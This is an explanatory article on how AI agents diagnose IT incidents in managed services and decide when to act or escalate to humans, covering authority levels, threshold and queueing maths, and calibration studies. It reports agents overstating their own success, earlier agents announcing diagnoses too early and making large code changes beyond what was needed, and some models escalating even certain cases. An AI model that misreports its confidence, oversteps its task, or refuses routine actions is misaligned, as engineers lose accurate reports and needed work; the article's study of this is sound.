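# AI Agents in Managed IT Services: Predicting Faults and Escalating Incidents to Humans

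## How IT services are monitored, and what agents now do in them

A managed service provider runs, monitors and maintains another organisation's IT systems under contract. Its customers range from small firms to operators of critical infrastructure, and it often depends on cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Providers and cloud companies have long used software to watch for problems. They now also use AI agents, in which a large language model queries a system's records, uses what it finds to choose what to check next, and in some cases changes the system itself. Some agents predict faults, many diagnose them, and a few carry out repairs. Whoever deploys an agent must decide when it may act and when it must call a human.

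In October 2026, Kyndryl, the infrastructure services company that IBM spun out in 2021, announced that it would put agents into the live IT operations of Toyota Finance, the Toyota group's car-finance arm. Dina (2026) reported in *Kyndryl will run AI agents inside Toyota Finance's live IT operations* that the agents will work on change management, infrastructure design and impact analysis, using Toyota Finance's rules and schedules to flag inconsistencies and risks. The companies disclosed no contract value, timeline or measured result.

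### Providers, support tiers and on-call shifts

The UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025), a factsheet on a cyber security bill, defines a managed service as ongoing management of a customer's IT under a contract, which the provider carries out by connecting to systems the customer relies on. Backing up data, monitoring device health, and managing routers and firewalls all qualify. A one-off installation does not, nor does selling software and occasionally patching it.

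The work is sensitive because of the provider's connection to its customers. This connection usually carries privileged access, which lets the provider change settings and reach data that ordinary users cannot, according to *Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers* (2022), an advisory from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in four other countries. A provider has such access to many customers at once, so trouble at the provider can spread to them. The UK government cites a May 2024 incident in which hackers reached the Ministry of Defence's payroll through a provider and put the personal data of about 270,000 serving personnel, reservists and veterans at risk.

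Support staff receive requests and fault reports as tickets, which they sort into levels. Atlassian's *Understanding the 5 IT support levels*, a guide from a company that sells help-desk software, describes the usual scheme. At level 0, users help themselves with help pages or a chatbot. Level 1 is a basic help desk for problems such as forgotten passwords and programs that need a restart. Level 2 handles outages and faulty hardware, level 3 consists of the most expert in-house staff, and level 4 is the outside vendors who made the product. When staff at one level cannot solve a problem, they pass the ticket up to the next. Many teams use only two or three levels.

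Serious faults also happen at night, so teams keep an on-call engineer, who is responsible for answering incidents during a shift. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter on its site reliability engineering (SRE) teams, gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services that users touch directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. The shorter time is needed because a service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter. If the engineer needs 15 minutes to reach a laptop, a single outage is enough to miss that target. Many teams therefore add a secondary engineer, who may catch the calls that the primary misses. An outside provider may also have to pay penalties for slow responses or downtime, which are often part of its service-level agreement, the contract terms that set uptime and response times.

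### From alert to incident

Engineers monitor a running service through its telemetry, the data that systems emit about their own behaviour. Telemetry consists of measurements, which are numbers recorded over time, such as memory use; logs, which are lines of text that a program writes as it runs; and traces, which follow a single request through all the services that handle it. An alert is an automatic notice that a measurement has crossed a limit or looks abnormal. Urgent alerts page the on-call engineer, usually by phone.

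*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI methods for running online services, defines an incident as an interval in which a service violates, or credibly threatens to violate, its operating objective. An alert, such as a memory warning on an idle test machine, may never amount to an incident. A single broken database can also set off dozens of alerts, because every service that depends on it may cross a limit of its own.

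Google advises teams to group related alerts so that each incident produces close to one alert, because engineers who get too many start to give less attention to serious ones. It puts the average time for an incident at about six hours, including root-cause analysis, repair and follow-up, so an engineer can handle two in a 12-hour shift.

### One incident in six stages

Zhao and colleagues divide incident handling into six stages: detect, triage, localise, diagnose, mitigate and learn. One of their examples, a faulty release of a payment service, can illustrate all six.

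The new release keeps objects in a cache (a temporary store in memory) with no size limit, so memory fills up. The program pauses more and more often to clear out unused objects, and calls to the payment service slow down. The checkout service, which makes those calls, times out and retries. If it retries twice, one purchase produces three requests, and the extra traffic slows payments further. Customers see timeouts and abandon their orders.

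To detect the problem, a monitoring system has to establish that behaviour is abnormal, when that began, and how severe it is. Here an alert fires because checkout responses take longer than a set limit. A lower limit would have caught the problem sooner but caused more false alerts on busy days.

Triage groups related alerts, sets a severity and finds an owner. In the payment case, the checkout service is working as designed, but triage could easily assign the incident to the checkout team because the timeouts appear there. Zhao and colleagues point out that retries and queues can make a component that is only affected by a fault look more abnormal than the one where the fault began.

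Localisation ranks the probable locations of the cause, and a good ranking would put the payment service and its latest release at the top. Diagnosis then explains the mechanism. Here, memory use has climbed since the release, the pauses have lengthened with it, and the retries followed. Human engineers often make mistakes at this stage too. Google gives the example of an alert that fires for the fourth time in a week, after an outside system caused the first three. The engineer is tempted to assume the same cause again and stop looking.

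An incident's root cause is the earliest condition in the chain of causes that someone could have acted on. In the payment case, the release is the root cause, the slow responses are a symptom, and the abandoned orders are the business impact.

Mitigation means any action that restores the service, whether or not it removes the root cause. An engineer can mitigate the payment service's fault in at least two ways. The first is to restart the service, which empties the memory, speeds up responses and clears the alert. But the same code is still running, so the cache starts to fill again at once. If it took six hours to cause trouble the first time, it will take roughly six hours to do so again. The second is to roll back, which means returning the service to the previous release. That release has no unlimited cache, so rolling back removes the cause. Requests have still piled up in queues,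 however, and recovery is complete only when response times and queues are both back to normal.

A restart can still be the right first response to an overnight incident, and a rollback has its own risks. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues), an account of how Google uses AI in its operations, warns that when dozens of changes have followed in quick succession, a rollback can also remove bug fixes and security patches. The difference between the two actions still matters for judging agents. Operators commonly track mean time to mitigate, the average time from the start of an incident to the restoration of service. An agent that restarts the payment service and finds the alert cleared ten minutes later would count as a success on that measure, even though customers would be getting timeouts again by lunchtime.

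In the last stage, learning, the team uses what it learned from the incident to prevent the next one or make it shorter. For the payment service, the team could add a test that runs each release long enough to expose a leak, or a new entry in the runbook, which contains written steps for handling known kinds of incidents.

### Three generations of tools

In the oldest tools, a statistical or machine-learning model takes in telemetry, a stream of measurements, and returns an anomaly score, a label or a forecast. In the payment case, such a model could flag the slow responses, and a forecasting model might predict trouble from the rising memory use before any customer noticed. These models are efficient and easy to deploy, but the engineer still has to work out what caused the signal.

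A second generation of tools added a map of which services depend on which others. With the map, a program can trace the trouble at checkout back to the payment service. But most of these tools are fixed pipelines that put the same kinds of input through the same steps in every incident. If the decisive clue is in a source the designers left out, such as the record of recent releases, the pipeline will miss it.

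Agents are the third generation. What sets them apart, on Zhao and colleagues' account, is that they select the next query or action from the current state of the investigation. Fluent text has nothing to do with it. The survey writes the agent's decision at step *t* as

dₜ ~ π(Bₜ, O₀:ₜ, Gₜ, Kₜ, T, P)

The decision d can be to run a query or test, take an action, call a human, or stop. The agent chooses d by a method π, based on the remaining candidate causes (B), everything observed so far (O), the current dependency map (G), operational knowledge such as runbooks (K), the available tools (T), and the rules and permissions (P). If d is an action, it must be one the agent may take without a new human decision. After each result, the agent revises its candidate causes and chooses again.

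In the payment incident, the agent might begin the loop with the checkout traces, which show that nearly all the waiting happens in calls to the payment service. It then checks that service's memory use and finds a steady climb. Either a memory leak or a surge of customers could explain the climb, so the agent looks up the latest release and compares machines that already run it with machines that do not. If both groups get the same traffic and memory climbs only in the first, the agent can rule out the surge. Even if it is then nearly certain of the cause, it can roll the release back only if its permissions include rollbacks.

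*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an incident handled by the Amazon team that runs the servers behind Kiro, a coding tool. An alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when responses from one AI model were stalling midway. Within 13 minutes and 35 seconds, an AI agent had added a diagnosis, the evidence and a recommended next step to the ticket. It had narrowed the possible causes to a software bug or a problem with scaling capacity, and the on-call engineer made the remaining decision in one typed sentence. Of all the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data.

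That proportion fits Zhao and colleagues' conclusion from comparisons in live operations that much of the agents' advantage came from gathering more evidence, and less from reasoning better about the same evidence. It also explains why vendors put so much work into connections. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent now natively supports AWS and Google Cloud*, from November 2026, gives the example of an inventory program that runs on Microsoft's cloud and reads its data from a database on Amazon's. When the program returns errors, an agent confined to one cloud can examine only the program or only the database. If nobody recorded the relevant measurement, the agent cannot recover it by reasoning, and can only request a new one or report that it cannot tell the remaining causes apart.

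The generations overlap in practice. Zhao and colleagues still prefer the older specialised models for scoring measurements at high frequency, and think language models are better used to interpret alerts and choose the next analysis. SuperDRI, which Microsoft uses for incidents in its cloud databases, pairs an agent with a map of past investigations. Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues (*SuperDRI*) built the map from more than 1,300 real incidents, and the agent moves through it while writing and running its own read-only queries.

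Agents have only recently become good at investigating incidents. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Introducing Devin Oncall*, the launch post for a commercial on-call agent, that until the past year agents announced answers too early and attempted large code changes when a rollback would have been enough. They have a product to sell, but this behavior is plausible for models trained to write code.

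### Four degrees of authority

An agent's authority to act is separate from its skill at diagnosis. A simple controller that can only restart a frozen machine, but does so without human approval, has more authority than an expert diagnostic agent that cannot change anything. Most systems in use have one of four degrees of authority.

Under *advice only*, the agent summarises and recommends, and a human gathers any further evidence and acts. Under *read-only investigation*, the agent chooses its own queries but cannot change the system. Under *action with approval*, it can prepare a change and carry it out once a human agrees. Under *bounded autonomous action*, it makes certain pre-approved changes without asking.

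Google and Zhao and colleagues both number their levels from L0 to L4, and the numbers do not match.

| Degree of authority | In the payment incident, the agent may | Zhao and colleagues | Papapanagiotou and colleagues (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | summarise the alerts it receives and suggest a rollback | L1 | L1 |
| Read-only investigation | query traces, memory and release records by its own choice | L2 | L1 |
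| Action with approval | prepare the rollback and run it after an engineer agrees | L3 | L2 |
| Bounded autonomous action | roll back at once, if rollbacks of this service are on its list | L4 | L3 |

The levels' plain names are safer to use than their numbers, which mean different things at Google and in the survey. Confusing the two schemes is most dangerous at L2, because Google's L2 agents can alter a live system once someone has agreed, while the survey's cannot alter anything. L0 means mostly manual work at Google but a model that scores supplied data in the survey. Google's L4, a system that handles unfamiliar incidents from start to finish and changes its plan as results come in, has no counterpart in the table. Levels can also overlap within one scheme. Papapanagiotou and colleagues list under L1 a command-line assistant through which engineers can start traffic drains, which redirect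 users away from a failing site, subject to a safety check.

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and classed each by the most autonomy it had shown in an evaluation, not by what its designers intended. Fourteen only gave advice, six investigated with read-only access, and none took actions that a human had to approve first. Two acted autonomously within set limits, but neither did so in a controlled comparison on live services. The audit covers research publications up to August 2026 and leaves out marketing claims, so it probably understates what companies now allow agents to do. Rachleff and colleagues report that at one customer their agent often fixes medium-severity problems before it pages an engineer.

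Google runs agents with several degrees of autonomy. Its AI Alert system is read-only and has about two minutes to attach recent changes, similar past incidents and possible causes to an alert before a human sees it. A second agent, AI Operator, investigates and selects a mitigation. An engineer has to approve the mitigation for critical operations, but the agent proceeds alone for minor incidents. After the mitigation, the agent waits for a set period, checks whether the alert has cleared, and starts a new investigation if it has not.

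AI Operator also escalates incidents, a term with two meanings in IT services. A support organisation escalates an incident by passing it up the tiers, from the help desk to a specialist or from a provider to its cloud company, usually because the next person knows more. An agent escalates by handing a decision to a human, and may do so for reasons other than skill. It may have found the cause but lack permission to act, or have permission but lack the evidence. One incident can involve both kinds of escalation, as when an agent alerts the on-call engineer, who checks the payment service and then calls in the developers who wrote the release. AI Operator hands over when it cannot identify a root cause or when the situation falls outside its safe limits, and it posts its whole investigation to the incident page so that the engineer does not have to start from scratch.

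## When to act and when to call a human: theory and model tests

An agent that has found the probable cause of a fault can act on it or pass it to a human, and both choices can cost money. A wrong repair may make an outage worse. A call takes up an engineer's time, and customers may wait while the engineer gets to a laptop. With rough figures for these costs, a company can work out how probable a diagnosis should be before the agent acts on it.

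### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that the agent's action is right, E the average cost of a wrong action, and H the cost of calling a human. A right action costs nothing extra, so acting costs (1 − p) × E on average. Escalating costs H. The agent should act only if (1 − p) × E is no more than H, which means

p ≥ 1 − H ÷ E

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold gives the lowest average cost if the agent's estimate of p is accurate. The proof assumes that the human always answers correctly and that an error costs more than a call.

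Suppose a call costs $50 of an engineer's time and a wrong restart of the payment service costs $500 in failed purchases. The threshold is 1 − 50 ÷ 500, or 0.90. A database failover, which moves work from the main database to a standby copy, is riskier because the copy may lack the latest orders. If a wrong failover costs $50,000, the threshold is 0.999.

If the outage costs the company another $300 while the human gets started, escalating costs $350. The failover threshold falls only to 0.993, but the restart threshold falls to 0.30. The agent should then try a restart even if it has only a 40% chance of working, because a failed restart costs just $150 more than escalating. This assumes that the $500 covers everything that follows from a failed restart. If it leaves out the cost of escalating afterwards, a failed restart costs $850 and the threshold is 0.59.

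*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), which studies a small language model that hands hard problems to a larger one, allows for human mistakes by assuming the expert is right with probability q. If H is the cost of asking the expert and E is the cost of an error, escalating has an expected cost of H + (1 − q) × E, and the threshold for acting becomes q − H ÷ E. As E grows, H ÷ E shrinks towards zero, so when errors are very expensive, the agent should act only if it is at least about as likely as the human to be right.

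| Assumptions | Threshold if a wrong restart costs $500 | Threshold if a wrong failover costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A call costs $50 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| A call costs $50 and the wait adds $300 | 0.30 | 0.993 |
| A call costs $50 and the human is right 95% of the time | 0.85 | 0.949 |

### Calibration

The rule works only as well as the agent's estimate of p. Calibration is the match between how confident an agent is and how often it is right. Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence in its restarts but is right 80% of the time. If a call costs $50 and the threshold is 0.90, the agent restarts without calling a human. It estimates that errors cost an average of $25 per restart, but they actually cost $100, twice the price of a call. Over 100 such incidents, the company loses $5,000 more than if the agent had called every time.

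The same overconfidence does no harm in the failover decision, because 95% is below that threshold and the agent calls a human anyway. It also does no harm when the restart threshold is 0.30, because 95% and 80% are both above it. Overconfidence costs money when the threshold lies between the confidence an agent reports and its true success rate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat a constant bias as a shift in the threshold. For example, an agent that overrates its chance of success by 15 points and has a threshold of 0.90 in effect acts whenever its true chance is 0.75 or better.

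With enough past cases, a company can correct such a bias by treating the agent's 95% as 80%. This does not help if the agent reports nearly the same figure for every incident. An agent that reports 80% for every incident and is right in 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 90% it would escalate them all. An agent also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers often measure discrimination as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

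Shaikh argues that better estimates of p matter more than a more sophisticated decision rule. In a simulation, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% when 30% of the failing attempts produced the same signals as successful ones. The share of cases escalated also fell, from 47% to 37%, because these failures looked like successes.

### Limited human attention

Suppose one engineer clears four cases an hour on average and agents escalate two an hour. The average case then waits 15 minutes before the engineer starts on it. If agents escalate three an hour, the average wait rises to 45 minutes.

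These figures come from the standard formula for a single queue. If cases arrive at λ an hour and the engineer can clear μ an hour, the average wait is λ ÷ (μ × (μ − λ)) hours. The formula assumes that cases arrive independently and at random, that handling times vary widely (an exponential distribution), that the engineer takes cases in order of arrival, and that the rates hold steady long enough for the queue to settle. Real incidents tend to come in clusters, so waits are probably longer in practice.

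Adding a third case each hour also delays the other two. Total waiting rises from 30 to 135 minutes for every hour of the shift, and the added case's own wait accounts for only 45 of the extra 105 minutes. If the $300 in the earlier example covers 15 minutes of outage, or $20 a minute, the added case costs $2,100 in waiting on top of the $50 call. At that cost, a restart is worth trying whatever its chance of success, and the failover threshold drops to 0.957.

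Research on learning to defer trains systems to decide whether to answer each case or pass it to a human expert. Much of it assigns a fixed penalty to consulting the expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes in that penalty the delay that a new case imposes on later ones in the queue. The threshold for acting alone therefore falls as the backlog grows. On a busy night, for example, an agent should restart a service itself on the same evidence that would have led it to escalate on a quiet night.

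The second problem Saketos and colleagues address is how the agent learns its own accuracy. In their model, it finds out whether an answer was right only if a human reviews it, after the case has been through the queue. An agent that becomes overconfident about one kind of case stops escalating it, so it gets no reviews that would reveal the mistake. They therefore have the agent use a low estimate of its accuracy until it has enough reviews. IT agents get some feedback without a human, since they can see whether an alert clears after a restart. But this is weak evidence that the fault is fixed, because an alert can clear while the underlying problem, such as a memory leak, remains.

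Tests of the method used small Qwen language models on mathematics and medical questions. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the agreement among its answers served as its confidence. When all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, a 4-billion-parameter model was right only 79% of the time, and a smaller one 68%. On the medical questions, a system that trusted agreement without correction fell short of the best possible policy by 20 to 65 times as much as the best version of the system that learned from reviews.

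Averages over long periods can also hide overload. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) limits how many cases each person receives in each period, because work that is balanced over a month can still be uneven from day to day. An on-call engineer can manage 60 escalations a month if two arrive each night, but not if 30 arrive in one night.

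### Gathering more evidence first

An agent can also run another query before choosing. Suppose a call to a human costs $50, the agent needs 90% confidence to restart a service, and its 80% confidence in the restart is well calibrated. Restarting now would cost $100 on average, so calling is the cheaper of the two. But suppose a $5 query has an 80% chance of raising the agent's confidence to 97% and a 20% chance of lowering it to 12%. At 97% the agent restarts, at an average cost of $15, and at 12% it calls, for $50. The average cost is $27 including the query, so the agent should run the query first rather than call immediately for $50.

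If the best possible result would raise the agent's confidence only to 88%, it would call a human whatever the result, and the $5 would be wasted. A query is worth running only if some result could change the decision. Queries also don't raise a well-calibrated agent's confidence on average. In the example, the agent's possible confidence levels after the query, weighted by their likelihood, average to the 80% it started with.

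Shaikh works out when an agent should stop gathering evidence. In a simulation, a rule that ignored the value of future evidence escalated 62% of cases at the first step. The best rule escalated 40% in total, cost less, and got 96.0% of answers right, compared with 93.4%.

Shaikh also tested a simpler version on 257 programming tasks. A small coding model passed a task to a larger one as soon as its estimated chance of success fell below a fixed threshold. Together the two models solved about 75% of the tasks, compared with 62% for the small model alone. They used 30% less computation than a system that let the small model finish before deciding whether to pass the task on. These results come from one run with one pair of models. Stopping early also means relying on a less reliable estimate, since its AUROC was 0.51 at the start, close to chance, and reached 0.76 only at the end.

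The larger model failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one got wrong. The incidents that are hardest for an agent may be hard for humans too. Engineers probably do worse on the cases agents escalate to them than they do overall, so a company that wants to know how reliable its engineers are as a backstop should look at those cases.

More evidence can also mislead an agent. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) warns that tools such as web search can make agents overconfident. An incident agent that has run 30 queries may produce a long, persuasive account of the wrong cause.

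### How eight models decide when to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested how eight language models make this choice, using two each from the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The questions came from records of human decisions: whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. A fifth set, on ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a check. The models tested on it escalated most of those cases regardless of what other information they had.

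In each trial, the model first received a case with a hint about how predictable it was, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, and made a prediction. It was then shown its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. By comparing cases with different hints, the researchers could plot how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They define a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalates half the time.

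The implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B came out above 100%, which means the fitted line predicts that they escalate more than half the time even when their prediction is certain to be right. Nobody had told the models what errors or calls cost, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. But a threshold of 53% suits a job in which an error costs about twice as much as a call to a human, while 91% suits one in which an error costs 11 times as much.

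Neither model size nor model family predicted the escalation threshold. A company that replaces its agent's model could therefore change how often the agent calls humans, even if every other setting stays the same.

To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the hint about accuracy, measured how often the model escalated, and found the stated accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some toxic comments. This indirect method assumes that removing the hint changes only a model's estimate of its accuracy, and not how readily it escalates at a given estimate.

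The researchers then tried to correct the behaviour of two models. They treated an error as four times as bad as an escalation, so a model should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They counted how often each model made the better choice under this weighting.

| Model | No change | Told the cost | Allowed to reason at more length | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
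| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of an error, and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice almost every time, including on the film questions, which were not in its training data.

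In all these trials, the hint stated the model's accuracy. When the researchers removed the hint, the fine-tuned model's score fell to about 84% across all cost ratios, and to between 48% and 68% at the ratio of four. Its arithmetic was still correct, but it used a made-up accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Training had taught it to apply the threshold rule but not to estimate how often it was right. An agent investigating a new incident has no such hint. None of the tasks came from IT operations, all were choices between two answers, and newer models have since replaced most of the ones tested.

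### Telling a model what a mistake costs

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models the scoring rules but gave them no accuracy figure. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the trial. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost everything, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions that they mostly got wrong. Telling them explicitly to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

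Scores improved when a program outside the model compared the model's reported confidence with the threshold and decided whether to answer. On the hardest questions, GPT-5-nano's average score at high penalties, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. Even with the program, all ten models scored below the zero that a model would get by never answering. They too often reported high confidence when they were wrong.

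*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) offers one reason for this. Models in the study rated their confidence in an answer and separately chose whether to commit to it or abstain. The ratings matched these choices more closely than they matched whether the answers were correct. A model's reported confidence can therefore be consistent with its decisions and still be a poor guide to whether it is right.

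A company can instead train a separate program to predict when the model is wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues did this for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), where a language model labels posts and humans review the doubtful ones. Their program combines the probability the model gave each label, its stated confidence, and any flag that the evidence or the policy was unclear. With GPT-4o-mini, the program escalated 148 of about 900 text cases, compared with 331 for the best simpler method, and the reported cost fell from $132 to $38.

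Their cost formula overstates the savings, though, because it adds the cost of every missed error and also subtracts the same amount for every caught one. Without the subtraction, the $38 becomes roughly $125, close to the $127 cost of trusting every label. Reviews could save little anyway, because each cost 64% as much as an error. Under the threshold rule, only labels with less than a 36% chance of being right were therefore worth reviewing. The program still beat the simpler methods on text. On videos, it saved money with some language models but not with others.

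Step-by-step reasoning made the moderation models more confident without improving their calibration, but it helped the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested. This is probably because reasoning helps a model use an accuracy figure it already has but does not give it a reliable one. For IT agents, this favours keeping the threshold in ordinary code and estimating p from the recorded results of past repairs.

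### Agents' forecasts of their own success

Those experiments mostly used single questions, but an incident agent takes many steps. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks, then asked the same models to estimate whether the finished work was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
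|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

All three models' confidence distinguished successful runs from failed ones slightly better when measured before the attempt than after it, although the differences could be due to chance. Plausible but wrong patches may have kept their confidence too high. Confidence fell during 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. An agent that escalated whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have called humans to both.

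Asking the models to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. GPT's estimates all fell by about the same amount, and a simple statistical correction would have done better. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for failed patches than for correct ones, though the samples were too small to be sure.

Training can also help. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent for predicting whether its whole attempt would succeed. In simulated household tasks, the average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In IT operations, recognising likely failures at the start would help an agent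 decide which incidents to take on, but would do less to warn it that an investigation was going wrong. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) addresses this second problem by estimating success from the record of the whole run, not just the final answer.

Newer models have become much better at one kind of escalation, asking for missing information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled three to five facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated human, which answered only questions about those gaps. The models of spring 2026 solved 75–89% of the tasks in up to three attempts when given all the facts, but 4–24% when they had to decide what to ask. GPT models rarely asked, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked many badly aimed questions on the database tasks.

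Many gaps became apparent only after work had begun. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore, but 11% when it had only the task description. A company therefore cannot rely on an agent to ask all its questions at the start.

In Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking as of early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.67 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.33, compared with 9.67 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, one of the models in the original paper. The scores are unlabeled but appear to be percentages of tasks solved. Given this rapid progress, findings from 2025 models may well understate what current ones can do. However, the ranking does not simply follow general ability. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.00, well below Meta's low-cost Muse Ember at 74.00.

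The share of tasks solved also doesn't account for needless questions. Trinh and colleagues measure these separately, and an agent that asks 50 questions to fill four of five gaps scores only 14.5%. The test deals with facts that a human certainly knows, but an agent considering a failover at 3 a.m. may have every available fact and still have to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

### Confidence in incident diagnosis

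Attempts to measure confidence in incident diagnosis go back at least to *PACE-LM* (2023), which used GPT-4 to estimate how likely a proposed root cause of a cloud incident was to be right. *ARGUS* (2026) shows that this is still difficult. It describes an agent that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. The confidence reported by an early version was poorly calibrated and changed between runs of the same incident.

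The developers replaced the self-report with a fixed rule. The agent's confidence label now depends on the share of its tool calls that succeeded and on how many other sources supplied evidence. The rule gives the same label for the same investigation record and is easy to check. But it measures how thorough the investigation was, and an agent can investigate thoroughly and still blame the checkout service for a fault in the payment service. To use such labels in the threshold rule, a company would have to record how often diagnoses with each label prove correct.

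Engineers may also get little from a confidence value alone. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) reports that engineers at Westermo, which makes industrial network equipment, tried agents that diagnose failures in nightly software tests. They found the confidence values hard to interpret, but valued the evidence in the reports even when they rejected the diagnosis.

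### When nobody knows what an error costs

The threshold rule needs an average cost of error, which companies seldom know. The average can depend on events too rare to appear in their records. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 wrong restarts cost $500 each, while one corrupts stored data and costs $2 million. The average is then about $2,500, and if escalation costs $350, the threshold should be 0.86. But a company with 200 wrong restarts on record would have an 82% chance of never having seen the $2 million kind, in which case it would estimate the average at $500 and set the threshold at 0.30. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that they assume fixed costs, as do Bachar and colleagues.

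The objection rules out trusting a single dollar figure, but a company can still use the rule to calculate how expensive an error would have to be before the agent should call a human. That threshold is H ÷ (1 − p), or $1,750 for an agent that is right 80% of the time when escalation costs $350. An engineer who cannot price a wrong restart may still be able to say whether it costs more than that on average. For the most expensive errors, the exact cost hardly matters, because by Shaikh's formula the choice then depends on whether the agent or the human is more likely to be right. That is also hard to determine, since it would take thousands of recorded failovers to tell a success rate of 99.9% from one of 99.8%.

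A company can also directly limit the damage an agent's action may cause. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can carry out a repair, escalate, wait for more evidence, or do nothing. The system scores each repair on how many services it could affect, how hard it would be to undo, and how uncertain its outcome is. If any score exceeds its limit, the system rejects the repair, however likely it is to work. For example, restarting a database and clearing a cache may each have a 70% chance of success, but the restart can affect far more services and is much harder to reverse.

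The researchers tested this on a ticket-booking application of 41 services, into which they injected faults such as memory shortages and lost network connections. In one case, a network fault cut off the payment service. Standard instructions called for a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress. The system rejected the restart as too hard to undo and instead drained the service's connections. The incident ended in 52 seconds.

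Across the whole test, 11.2% of the system's decisions led to failed or harmful repairs, compared with 18.3% for a program that always followed the runbook. Part of the gain came from calling humans, which the system did in 36.5% of decisions and the runbook program never did. In a fairer comparison, where several methods all escalated about 34% of the time, the rate of failed or harmful repairs was 11.4% for the system and 13.8–14.8% for the others. The system also escalated less as the on-call engineer got busier, as it should according to the queueing argument.

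Dai and colleagues' training data came from a program that imitated an imperfect operator, not from records of real operators. The program worked with a known set of faults and chose from 12 possible repairs. Rare $2 million disasters would be missing from such data unless someone had added them. The rate of bad repairs also exceeded the overall limit, reaching 11.2% when the limit was 10% and 7.8% when it was 5%. An operator with a firm maximum rate would have to set the limit well below it or remove the most dangerous actions from the agent's list.

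## Production trials of fault prediction and preventive repair

Cloud companies already let software act within such limits when it predicts that a server is about to fail. Most of these systems are statistical models with a short list of permitted actions, not language-model agents, but they act without asking a human. Their operators have also tested them in randomised trials on live servers. In the survey of 22 systems described earlier, no language-model system with that much authority had undergone such a trial.

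### Signals and warning time

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, which are software computers that customers rent. If the server fails, they all go down. Microsoft's Narya, which began running in Azure in June 2019, predicts such failures and tries to prevent the interruptions. According to *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020), a failure is predictable only if it develops gradually and some telemetry records the decline. Parts that wear out and programs that leak memory often meet both conditions.

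Narya reads signals from every layer of the server, including disk read errors and remaining spare disk capacity, processor and memory errors, and device driver timeouts. It also counts failed attempts to create a virtual machine, which can expose a faulty server that still appears to be running.

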